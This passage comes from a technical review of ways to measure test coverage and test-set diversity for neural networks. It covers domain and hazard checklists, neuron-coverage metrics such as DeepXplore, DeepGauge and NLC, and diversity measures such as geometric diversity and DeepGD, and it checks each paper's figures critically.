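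Empty bins, which the study blames for the gap between the two measures, cannot explain all of it. More than 99% of the bearing bins contain data, so empty bins add at most about 0.1 to a KL divergence of 1.12. The published values of V are probably also too small. When two distributions nearly match, the KL divergence is about V²/2. For distance, that would be 0.0002, but the published KL divergence is about 100 times as large. An extra division by the number of bins minus one, before taking the square root, would explain this. The paper's formula has no such step, but its discussion mentions normalising by the degrees of freedom, which would be the same thing. Without that division, V for relative altitude would be about 1.7 instead of 0.17. All four variables that fail on KL divergence would also fail on V, so the two measures would hardly disagree about which variables have a serious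 mismatch.

A filled bin proves very little, because one row of data is enough to fill it, even if the network gave the wrong advice for that row. Bins for single variables also don't show whether the data include dangerous combinations, such as a small altitude difference with only a few seconds left.

The April study, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), covers combinations of inputs. The team divided the vertical system's inputs into 100 ranges of relative altitude, 32 of vertical speed and 60 of time, which makes 192,000 combinations, or cells. They then removed cells from which a near-collision could not happen. For example, an aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet a minute covers at most 533 feet in 10 seconds. With a safety margin of 100 feet, the team could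 remove cells in which two aircraft were more than 633 feet apart in altitude 10 seconds before their closest approach. They also removed cells in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. The 1.97 million rows of data filled only 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 cells, or 2.6%. The team can use the list of 74,415 empty cells to generate new simulations.

The paper's claim that the reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination seems too strong. The team cut 99.7% of the 55.3 million input cells by treating the network's previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed as single values. The other aircraft always flew level in these simulations, so even 100% coverage would not show how the network handles one that climbs. Removing cases where the aircraft are moving apart also assumes that the network will not send them back towards each other, an error that tests should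 be able to find.

Stefani and colleagues call coverage "necessary but not sufficient" for safety, because reaching a cell does not guarantee that a fault there will show up in the output.

### Lists that start from hazards

A list of cells contains only what its writers thought of, and a written description of the domain rarely mentions lens reflections or exposure times. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) adapts a method from the chemical industry, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), to help people think of more. In a HAZOP, experts combine each parameter of a system with guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse" and ask what could go wrong.

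The team divided computer vision into seven places where information can be lost, from the light source to the algorithm. They combined 52 parameters with 17 guide words to get 884 combinations to discuss. For example, "light intensity" and "more" suggest an overexposed object, while "texture" and "no" suggest a blank wall, where a stereo camera cannot match points between its two images. The work took a year and produced 947 entries. Zendel's dissertation, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (2023), contains a later version of the list with more than 1,000 entries.

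To try out the list, six experts picked the 289 entries relevant to stereo vision and looked for them in three standard test sets. They found 34 in the first, 57 in the second and 76 in the third, so the best set covered only 26%. The effects of fog or other media, multiple light sources and the sensor itself were often missing from all three. Across six algorithms and the three test sets, the error rate was higher in image areas that the experts had marked as hazardous, at between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate for the whole image.

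The experts marked areas that looked difficult, so higher error rates there are not surprising. The list of about 200 relevant hazards missing from each test set is more useful, because each entry describes a test that someone could add. The catalogue does not indicate how common or dangerous a hazard is in a particular product, so a team still has to decide which entries need tests first.

### Factors missing from the list

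All these methods can miss weaknesses that don't match any condition people have a word for, as Willers and colleagues described in 2020. People list conditions such as rain or dusk, but a network responds to patterns of pixel values. Willers and colleagues therefore recommend targeted tests for known or predictable problems. They also call for field data collected at random within the operational domain, because unknown problems can be found only "by chance". They also suggest sampling from a learned description of the images, which may reveal gaps that the written list does not.

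The Mount Sinai X-rays stored with black and white reversed are a good example of an unknown factor, because a list of diseases, ages and scanner types would probably not have included reversed images.

Finding rare factors this way takes a lot of data. If an unlisted condition occurs in one scene in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 independent random scenes for a 95% chance of including it at least once. If the system fails in only half of such scenes, the team needs about 60,000 for the same chance of seeing a failure. Someone also has to notice the failure and work out what caused it.

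Random data can also give a rough idea of how much is still missing. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical result, approximates the share of future inputs that will belong to unseen types by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of inputs collected so far. If 12 conditions each appeared once in 30,000 scenes, about 0.04% of future scenes will involve a condition the team has not yet seen. The estimate assumes that people recognise a new condition when they see it, and it applies only to the places and seasons in which the team collected the data.

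Adding a newly discovered factor to the list lowers coverage. If all 108 cells in the earlier example had enough tests, adding spray from lorries as a factor would double the number of cells to 216 and cut coverage from 100% to 50%. A company that rewards high coverage therefore gives its engineers a reason not to look for new factors.

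## Measuring how much of the network the tests exercise

Some researchers have tried to measure coverage by recording which of the network's internal parts respond to the test set, rather than by checking the tests against a written list of input types. If this worked, it could reveal gaps that nobody had thought to list.

### From lines of code to neurons

The idea comes from code coverage, which is little help with a neural network because nearly every input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) checked this on 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware, and found that ten random inputs were enough to run every line of each network's code.

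They proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small computing unit that combines numbers from the previous layer into one output, its activation, and passes it on. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input. For a network with neurons N and a test set T,

NC(T) = (number of neurons n in N with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (number of neurons in N),

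where out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n for input x. (The printed formula has "for all x", but the text and the experiments use "at least one".)

For example, a network with four neurons in one layer might produce these activations for three test images.

| Test image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Dusk | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
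| Night | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only neurons 1 and 2 count as covered, so neuron coverage is 2/4, or 50%. For the same three images, coverage is 100% at a threshold of 0.25 and 25% at 0.75.

Pei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75, after rescaling the activations in each layer to run from 0 to 1. The ten inputs that ran all the code never covered more than 34% of the neurons, and in the largest image classifier they covered 0.3%. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs covered nearly 100%. Both results could be correct, since coverage depends heavily on the threshold and the network.

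The contrast between 100% and 34% is also weaker evidence for neuron coverage than it looks, because any strict enough count would have room to rise. A second experiment by Pei and colleagues is more informative. They compared pairs of handwritten digits in a network with 268 neurons, where each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 46. Which neurons are active therefore depends on what the image shows, so a test set without some of the digits will probably leave more neurons inactive.

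The analogy with code is weakest when a failure depends on a combination of neurons. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that tells faces from cars and has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. It might mistake a clown for a car because both neurons are active at once. But an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons, so a test set without a clown could reach 100% neuron coverage. Four neurons have 16 combinations of on and off, and two tests can cover all four neurons while producing only two of those combinations. Some later measures count combinations, but their number soon becomes unmanageable in a large network.

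### DeepGauge and surprise coverage

Researchers responded with finer measures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on the subject and describes dozens of these measures. The best known come from DeepGauge, a set published in 2018. Two of the three below require first running the training data through the network to record each neuron's lowest and highest activation.

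- k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections and gives the share of all sections that the tests reach. If every range in the example runs from 0 to 1 and k is 4, the three images reach 7 of 16 sections, or 44%.
- Boundary coverage is the share of regions outside the training range that the tests reach. Each neuron has two such regions, one below its minimum and one above its maximum. The three images reach none of the eight.
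- Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. Neuron 1 has the highest activation for all three images, so top-1 coverage is 25%. Top-2 coverage is 75%, because neurons 2 and 4 each come second at least once.

Full boundary coverage is not a sensible target. It would require inputs that push every neuron's activation both above and below its range on the training data, and valid inputs may never do this. Many networks use neurons whose output cannot fall below zero, so activations below the training range are often impossible.

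Surprise coverage, introduced in 2019, uses the whole pattern of activations. An input's surprise measures how much its activations differ from those of the training data. Some versions calculate a distance, and others estimate how improbable the activations are. The tester sets an upper limit, divides the range below it into equal buckets, and calculates the share of buckets that contain at least one test. With a limit of 10 and five buckets, tests with surprise values of 0.5, 1.2 and 7 fill two buckets, so coverage is 40%. The aim is a test set that ranges from familiar to very unfamiliar inputs. However, a night scene and a picture of random noise may fall into the same bucket, even though only the night scene is a valid input.

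### DeepXplore's search for disagreements

Pei and colleagues also used neuron coverage as a goal for generating tests. Their tool, DeepXplore, needs at least two networks trained for the same task and an input that they all assign to the same class, c. It picks one network at random and changes the input in small steps to increase

(the other networks' total confidence in c) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's confidence in c) + λ₂ × (the activation of a neuron not yet covered).

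The first two terms push the networks towards disagreement, and the third raises coverage. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. At each step, DeepXplore calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the total, then adjusts the pixels to increase it. To keep the images realistic, it limits the changes, for example to altering the brightness of the whole picture or adding small black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens. It stops when the networks disagree. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on the original road scene but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

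Nobody has to label these images, because if the networks assign different classes to the same image, at least one of them is wrong. The method cannot detect an error that all the networks make.

In one experiment, the team ran the search on handwritten digits with and without the coverage term, three times each. The term raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements found by about 12%, from 2,394 to 2,114 over the three runs. With the term, the images that caused disagreement were 7% to 30% further from their starting images. Pei and colleagues treat this as greater diversity and argue that a large number of failures means little if they share one cause. That is a fair point, but distance from the starting image doesn't show how much the failures differ from one another or whether they have different causes.

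### Early evidence against neuron coverage

A coverage measure is useful only if raising it leads testers to errors they would otherwise miss, and several early studies doubted that it does. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports a preliminary exploration of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. These examples were spread throughout the finely divided space that coverage measures define, while natural inputs were very sparse there. The paper concluded that the errors credited to high coverage more probably came from the search for adversarial inputs. The DeepXplore experiment fits this explanation, since its search found more disagreements when the coverage term was switched off.

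A year later, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reported the most damaging result. When the researchers deliberately raised neuron coverage while generating test sets, the tests found fewer defects, the inputs were less natural, and the network's answers to them were more biased towards particular classes. A team that aims for high coverage could therefore end up with a worse test set.

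Other work from 2020 was less stark. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, studied whether coverage correlates with model quality, and later critics cite their work as evidence that the correlation is too weak. For automated driving, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage and its Application to Test Generation* (2020) describes the link between high neuron coverage and safety-related qualities as "elusive". Guo and colleagues connect a small dip in publications in 2021 with this scepticism. Interest recovered from 2022, largely because researchers proposed new measures.

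### NLC and the properties a coverage measure needs

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, blamed the poor results on treating each neuron as a separate unit that is either on or off. Activations are continuous, and the neurons in a layer work together. Yuan and colleagues drew up eight requirements for a better measure, among them that it should reflect correlations between neurons, be quick to update, and have no settings to tune. Their own proposal, NLC (short for NeuraL Coverage), meets all eight. For a layer of m neurons it is

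NLC(layer) = (1/m²) × (sum of |cov(i, j)| over all i and j from 1 to m),

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of the activations of neurons i and j over the test set. If i and j are the same neuron, this is the variance, which measures how widely its activations spread. The score for the network is the sum over its layers.

One experiment compared three test sets for a network that judges film reviews. The first had 17,500 real reviews. The second had the same number of texts, made by shuffling the words of only 100 reviews, and the third had ten times as many shuffled texts. Relative to the training data, NLC rose by 1,280 for the real reviews, 11 for the smaller shuffled set and 133 for the larger one. Most of the older measures were highest for the larger shuffled set. NLC clearly succeeded in this comparison, but the result is little evidence about whether it helps to find errors.

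*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic problem with NLC. Because NLC is based on variance, adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set still contains both original tests.

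Yuan and colleagues had foreseen this and proposed ignoring any test that would lower the score. But the score then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100, and +5 and −5 are ignored. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and it rises to 62.5 once +10 and −10 are added. Kim and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling the test images 20 times for each of three image classifiers. The highest and lowest scores differed by up to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and 10.4% on ImageNet.

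The covariances are also a problem, because they can make NLC fall when tests are added. Suppose two tests give a pair of neurons activations of (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both variances and the covariance are 1, so NLC is 4/4 = 1. Adding tests with activations of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) gives the set every combination. The variances stay the same, but the covariance drops to 0 and NLC falls to 0.5. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which would rise from 0 to 1 in this example. They accept that the determinant can also fall when tests are added. It is also always zero for a layer with at least as many neurons as tests, which would be a problem for small test sets.

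They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total score, so they recommend reporting each layer separately.

Kim and colleagues argue that a coverage measure should never fall when tests are added, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum so that testers know when to stop. A measure that counts how many items on a fixed list the tests have reached always has all three properties.

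| Measure | Settings the tester chooses | Maximum | Effect of adding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Threshold | 100% | Stays the same or rises |
| k-multisection coverage | Number of sections | 100% | Stays the same or rises |
| Boundary coverage | None | 100%, often unreachable | Stays the same or rises |
| Top-k coverage | k | 100% | Stays the same or rises |
| Surprise coverage | Buckets and upper limit | 100% | Stays the same or rises |
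| NLC | None | None | Can fall, or depends on order |

Two of the team, Kim and Yoo, had helped devise surprise coverage, which fares better than NLC in their review. But the team's objections to NLC are easy to check by hand, and they hold. NLC is closer to a measure of diversity, because it doesn't measure what fraction of a list of items the tests cover.

Besides having the three properties, a useful measure must rise when a test set becomes better at exposing faults. Ordinary code coverage has all three, but a single image was enough to reach 100% for most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested. Kim and colleagues recommend checking whether a measure meets this further requirement by using real faults or deliberately planted ones, and by comparing a series of test sets, each containing the one before.

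Yuan and colleagues assumed that an ordinary test set should score higher than a set of images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answers. In a small trial, Kim and colleagues ran both kinds of set on 101 networks with planted faults. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the faults and the altered ones exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but the result does not support the assumed ranking.

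### Coverage in language models

Most of this work used image classifiers, but Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on the language models BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, Llama and T5. These models have between 12 million and 7 billion parameters and are small and old by current standards. Four of the tasks were classification (sorting news stories, judging sentiment, recognising equivalent questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another), and the other two were translation and summarising.

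The team first checked whether coverage rises more with inputs that cause errors than with other new inputs. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. One version had small changes, such as a misspelling, that left the model's answer the same. The other had changes that made the answer wrong. They then added each group to the original texts and compared how much coverage rose.

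Coverage rose by almost the same amount with harmless changes as with harmful ones. In models of the GPT-2 and Llama type, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless changes and 22.1 points with the harmful ones. In T5, it rose slightly more with the harmless changes. The average extra gain from errors across all measures and models is 0.32% in the abstract and 0.28% in the results text, but about 0.23 percentage points when calculated from the published table. By that table, harmless changes produced about 95% of the rise that harmful ones did. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so errors probably do have some effect, but it is far too small for a tester to use.

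The measures did better at recognising diversity. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets of near-copies made from a small sample of them. A measure passed if it scored the originals highest, then a large set of near-copies, then a smaller one. The team tested 11 versions of the seven measures, with different settings, on each of three models, giving 33 configurations. They report that 26 passed, but the published scores support only 25, because one configuration marked as a pass scored the originals at 0.479 and the large set of near-copies at 0.481. On translation and summarising, 18 of 22 configurations passed.

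The second comparison concerned class balance. A configuration passed if it gave the lowest score to 2,500 texts from one class, a higher score to 5,000 texts from that class, and the highest to 5,000 texts split evenly between two classes. Of the 33 configurations, 30 passed. Across both comparisons, many of the failures came from NLC or from low thresholds. For instance, BERT's neuron coverage was already at or near 100% with a threshold of 0.25, so it could hardly rise further.

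These comparisons are easy because a tester can count classes and search for near-copies without measuring neurons. Coverage would be more valuable if it could reveal a missing type that nobody had labelled, such as texts in a particular dialect, but the study did not test this. It did find that coverage generally rose with the number of distinct originals in a set of fixed size. This suggests a modest use for coverage on unlabelled data, where an unusually low score for a set of its size would be a reason to look for repetition.

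### Using coverage to guide a search

The better defence of these measures is that they can guide a search for new tests even if their scores mean little. A search only needs a signal that an input has produced new behaviour in the network, not a maximum score or a score at which testing is complete. Kim and colleagues accept this use for NLC, except for the problem that its scores can fall.

Ren and colleagues tested the idea with 1,000 starting texts, which their program altered by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. In the guided versions, altered texts that raised coverage became new starting points. Each search produced 10,000 variants. The table includes upper-boundary coverage, which counts only activations above the training range.

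| Measure guiding the search | Variants that changed the model's answer | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | Not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Upper-boundary coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The gain from using all three measures is given as 4.56% in the abstract but 3.35% in the introduction. The table supports the abstract's figure if it means percentage points, since (2,045 − 1,589) / 10,000 = 4.56%. The gain relative to the unguided search is 29%. Neuron coverage alone added only 15 variants, which could easily be chance.

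A gain of 29% is useful if the guidance takes little computation. At its observed rate, the unguided search would need about 12,900 variants to find as many changed answers, but we cannot tell which method is faster without the unguided search's running time. For translation and summarising, the guided search with all three measures took more than two hours. It lowered BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference text, by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% for unguided changes.

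The count of changed answers may also overstate how many tests are useful. Changing the tense of a sentence can change whether it follows from another, so some of the new answers may be correct. Many of the others may come from the same fault, as Pei and colleagues warned about their own images. The study didn't examine deliberate attacks, such as hidden instructions in a prompt, so the gain may not carry over to security testing.

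A team that uses coverage this way should judge the search by the distinct faults it finds among valid inputs. Harel-Canada and colleagues' results are a good reason not to set a coverage target as well, since the search can meet one with unnatural inputs. A coverage score also can't replace the list of input types, because a neuron that was active for one daytime image counts as covered even if the test set has no night scenes.

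## Measuring how different the test inputs are

A list of input types does not show how much the inputs within each type differ. In SMIRK's child scenarios, for example, using 616 different children instead of one would not have raised coverage. Several measures are meant to capture these differences by comparing inputs with one another. Most of them need neither the system under test nor the correct answers, so a buyer can use them even if the developer keeps the network secret.

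### Geometric diversity

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, adapted a measure that machine learning researchers already used to pick varied training data. Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly, because a slight shift of the camera changes almost every pixel. The team therefore ran each image through a separate network, the feature extractor, which turns it into a list of numbers describing shapes, textures and colours. They used VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1. The lists form a matrix V with one row per image and one column per feature. The geometric diversity of a test set S is

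G(S) = det(V Vᵀ).

Each entry of V Vᵀ is the dot product of two images' feature vectors. The determinant of this matrix is the squared volume of the box whose edges are those vectors. The volume is large when the vectors point in very different directions and close to zero when they are similar.

For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the table has ones on its diagonal and cos θ elsewhere, so G = 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ. G is about 0.03 at 10 degrees, 0.5 at 45 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees.

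In a larger set, adding an image multiplies G by the squared distance between its vector and the closest combination of the vectors already there. For an exact duplicate this distance is zero, which makes the score of the whole set zero, so testers have to remove duplicates first. With 512 features, any set of more than 512 images also scores zero, because at least one vector is a combination of the others. Testers with larger sets have to use a layer of the extractor that has more features.

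Near-duplicates also lower the score sharply. If 100 vectors of length 1 are all at right angles except for one pair that is 1 degree apart, their score is 0.0003. The score is about the same when every pair is 84.3 degrees apart, so one near-duplicate pair can lower the score as much as a slight similarity among all the images. Because the determinant quickly becomes too large for a computer to store, the team used its logarithm.

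### Standard deviation and compression distance

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried two other measures. The first combines the standard deviations of each feature over the test set into one number. It is quick to calculate, but two tight groups of inputs far apart can score higher than evenly spread inputs. For a single feature, the values 0, 0, 1 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.5, while 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.37.

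The second, normalized compression distance, relies on the fact that similar files compress well together. If C(x) is the compressed size of file x, the distance between two files is

(C(x and y together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

If two files each compress to 100 kilobytes and compress to 110 together, the distance between them is 0.1. If they share nothing, they compress to 200 together and the distance is 1. The version for whole test sets extends this formula.

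To compare the measures, the team drew 20 sets of 100 images from a single class, then replaced images step by step until each set covered all ten classes equally. Geometric diversity rose at every step, and the standard deviation rose with occasional dips. Compression distance barely changed, with averages between 0.9895 and 0.9913, and took about an hour per set to compute. The team dropped it, though they suspect that another image format or compressor might work better. Compression distance probably suits text better, since compressors work by finding repeated strings. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) uses compression distance, along with distances between numerical descriptions of texts, to select tests for applications built on language models.

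### Diversity and faults in six networks

Aghababaeyan and colleagues studied the more important question of whether diverse test sets expose more faults. They used six combinations of network and image collection: two each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and one each for SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes. The networks were all small, with accuracies between 83% and 88%, which is very low for MNIST in particular.

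In preliminary experiments, the team found no significant correlation between a set's diversity and the number of images the network got wrong. They argued that this was the wrong count, because many wrong outputs have the same cause, and estimated the number of separate faults instead:

1. They ran the network on the training and test images and kept the images it got wrong.
2. They described each of these by its 512 VGG-16 features, its correct class and the network's answer.
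3. They reduced these 514 numbers to a few with a standard algorithm.
4. A second algorithm grouped images that lay close together. The team counted each dense group, or cluster, as one fault and discarded isolated images.

This gave between 85 and 187 faults per network. For each combination, the team drew 60 random samples at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They measured the rank correlation between a sample's score and the number of faults it revealed. A rank correlation is 1 if the two always rise together and about 0 if they are unrelated. They repeated this for seven coverage measures, which gave 30 tests of each measure.

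| Measure | Significant positive correlations, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage (probability version) | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Upper-boundary coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage (distance version) | 0 |

The coverage measures did little better than chance, which would produce about one success in each row. This agrees with the other evidence against neuron coverage.

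The correlations for geometric diversity are consistent but modest. In four of the six combinations, they range from 0.25 to 0.39, with a mean of 0.31. At that strength, the more diverse of two random sets will be the one with more faults about 60% of the time, ignoring ties. The underlying relationship may be stronger, because random samples from one collection differ little in diversity and mistakes in counting faults weaken any correlation.

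The results are also more uniform than expected. With 60 samples, a true correlation of 0.31 reaches significance only about two times in three, so 30 successes out of 30 should happen less than once in a thousand attempts. The correlations should also vary with a standard deviation of about 0.12, but the standard deviation of the 20 values in those four combinations is only 0.04. The paper does not comment on this. The uniformity makes independent replication more valuable than usual, though it doesn't prove the finding wrong. Later papers have mostly built on the result without replicating it.

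### Clusters as a stand-in for faults

Nobody can count a network's faults directly, so everything above depends on the clusters. The team checked the clusters by retraining the two CIFAR-10 networks. For each of a network's ten largest clusters, they added 85% of the cluster's images to the training data and tested the retrained network on the other 15%. The retrained networks got an average of 67% of these images right for one network and 69% for the other, but only 28% and 30% of the images from other clusters.

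So the images in a cluster share something that retraining can fix. It is less clear whether their errors have a single cause, because training on images with the same label and a similar appearance would probably help anyway. Retraining without the added images might also have fixed some errors, but the study does not report such a test.

A second worry is circularity. VGG-16 supplies the features for both the diversity score and the clusters, so a set that is spread out in that feature space might reach more clusters regardless of what the tested network does. To test for this, the team clustered all the test images, including those the networks classified correctly. In eight comparisons, samples that reached more of these clusters did not find significantly more faults. This is reassuring, but if reaching more kinds of image does not help find faults, it is hard to see why a wider spread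 in the same features would. Clustering the errors with a different feature extractor would have been a cleaner check.

Other researchers count faults by the pair of correct and predicted labels, so that every 7 read as a 1 is the same fault. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) uses this count and ranks its own method third. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) reports a gain of 17.5% to 37.6% over rival methods in a count of error types. Pairs are easy to count but coarse. Ten classes allow only 90 pairs, whereas Aghababaeyan and colleagues found 177 clusters for one CIFAR-10 network. A cat mistaken for a dog at night and one mistaken for a dog in snow would count as a single fault. How well a method appears to perform can therefore depend on whether faults are counted by pairs or by clusters.

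For safety-critical use, the most serious problem with the clusters may be that some images are discarded. Between 3% and 9% of the wrong outputs on the test images belonged to no cluster. The team considers discarding them acceptable because frequent errors matter more. That is reasonable for low-risk software such as a photo album, but in safety-critical use an error without close neighbours may be the only sign of a rare and dangerous type of input.

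### Choosing which inputs to label

A company may have millions of unlabelled images from its cars but only enough money to label a few thousand. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) uses geometric diversity to choose which ones to label. In one example with two sets of four handwritten digits, the set with more similar digits scores 13.20 and the more varied set scores 18.28. If these scores are natural logarithms, the more varied set's squared volume is about 160 times as large.

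Their tool, also called DeepGD, combines diversity with uncertainty, because a varied set of easy images exposes nothing. For each image, it calculates a Gini score from the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes:

Gini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₘ²).

An input's Gini score is 0.5 if the network is evenly split between two classes, and 0.04 if it is 98% sure of one of them. DeepGD starts with random sets of inputs, each as large as the budget allows. It then repeatedly mixes and alters these sets, keeping those that have both a high average Gini score and high geometric diversity.

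In tests on the same four image collections, DeepGD found more faults than nine other methods of choosing images. It beat the second-best method by at most 4 percentage points. Excluding random selection, which did much worse, it beat the worst of the methods that also ignore the network's internals by up to 14 points. The second-best method varied from case to case, which favors DeepGD even where its lead is small. But circularity is a bigger concern here, because DeepGD chooses images that are spread out in VGG-16's feature space, and the team then counts faults as clusters in that space.

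DeepGD also has to calculate determinants for a great many candidate sets. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs*, offer a faster measure. Two of the three also worked on DeepGD. A model trained on images and captions supplies the ten words or phrases, called concepts, that fit each image best. If pⱼ is the share of concept j among all those assigned to the set, its diversity is the entropy

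−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ).

A set in which every image has the same ten concepts scores 3.3, and a set spread evenly over 1,000 concepts scores 10. Calculating this score for 5,000 ImageNet images takes 12.5 milliseconds, compared with 438 milliseconds for geometric diversity.

The two measures agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 using one captioning model and 0.76 to 0.94 using another. However, the team built the test sets by gradually adding classes, so any two measures that respond to the number of classes would agree. The result shows little about variety within a class, the kind that matters for a pedestrian detector. It also doesn't test the link with faults, which the paper takes from the 2021 study.

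### The case for searching directly for errors

In *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) reject diversity as a goal for choosing test inputs. They argue that testers of ordinary software look for variety because a bug could be anywhere in a complicated program, whereas a classifier has a simple structure and can fail in one clearly defined way, by giving the wrong class. They therefore recommend directed testing, which means looking for inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong.

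Testers start with labelled images that the network classifies correctly, and alter them in ways that should not change the answer, such as a small rotation or faint noise. One of the six measures they use is the margin, which is the highest score the network gives any wrong class minus its score for the correct class. Suppose the network scores one altered image of a stop sign 5.0 for "stop" and 4.8 for "speed limit", and scores another 5.0 and 2.0. The margins are −0.2 and −3.0, so the first image is closer to failure and deserves attention first. For faint noise, testers can estimate the margin without running the network on every altered image by using the gradient, which describes how the scores respond to small changes in each pixel.

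On four image datasets and three types of network, directed scores found more errors than diversity measures in every setting. With faint noise, the inputs that diversity measures ranked highest hardly ever caused an error.

This is strong evidence about a narrower question than the title suggests. The diversity measures that Wang and colleagues discuss use activations or outputs, as neuron coverage does, and don't include geometric diversity. Wang and colleagues also count errors rather than faults, so 100 errors on rotated stop signs would count for more than ten errors with ten different causes.

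Still, critics of diversity-based selection are right that diversity alone is an inefficient way to find errors. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues concede that a selection based only on diversity may consist of inputs the network handles correctly. Their method, like DeepGD, also relies heavily on uncertainty. It fills the first tenth of the selection with the most uncertain images, then goes through the rest in order of uncertainty, adding an image only if it makes the selection more diverse. The two sides therefore disagree less in practice than they seem to, and what they still dispute is whether finding a second error of the same kind is useful.

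### Input distribution coverage

Like NLC, diversity scores have no natural maximum. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, turn learned features into a checklist of known length. They train a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of networks, on the training images. One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the other rebuilds the image from that list. The second network can rebuild images well only if the list captures the main ways the images differ.

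Their simplest example is dSprites, a collection of 64 × 64 pixel images of white shapes on a black background. The autoencoder reduces the 4,096 pixels in each image to six numbers, five of which correspond to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. The sixth carries no information, so the method ignores it.

The method then divides each useful number into ranges and counts combinations of ranges, much as engineers do with weather and light. With four ranges for each of five features, there are 10 pairs of features with 16 combinations each, or 160 in all. Each image covers 10 of them, so the first image brings coverage to 6.25%. The method leaves out combinations that are too improbable under the training data. A developer of a critical system can set the probability cutoff so that the count includes 99.999% of the distribution, while 95% may be enough for other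 systems. Before counting, the method also filters out test images that do not resemble the training data.

Dola and colleagues report that coverage rises with the number of error-revealing inputs in a test set, and that it is more sensitive to new kinds of generated tests than neuron-based measures are. Nobody has to list the factors by hand, which could help with factors that people have no word for.

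The weakness is that the list comes from the training data. *TEASMA* (2023) notes that the method works only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If the training images contain no night scenes, the autoencoder is unlikely to learn a feature for darkness, and the filter may throw out the night scenes that would reveal the gap. The method is therefore better at finding neglected combinations of familiar features than at finding missing types of input.

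### Latent space class dispersion

A more recent measure uses the tested network itself as the feature extractor. In *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025), Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues take the activations in the last hidden layer and calculate the centre of each class from the training images. The dispersion of class i in a test set is the average distance of its images from that centre:

LSCD(i) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n,

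and the score for the test set is the average over all classes. Three images at distances 1, 1 and 4 give a dispersion of 2. A score close to that of the training images suggests that the test set contains only familiar cases. The measure needs both correct labels and access to the network, so it gives up the main practical advantages of geometric diversity.

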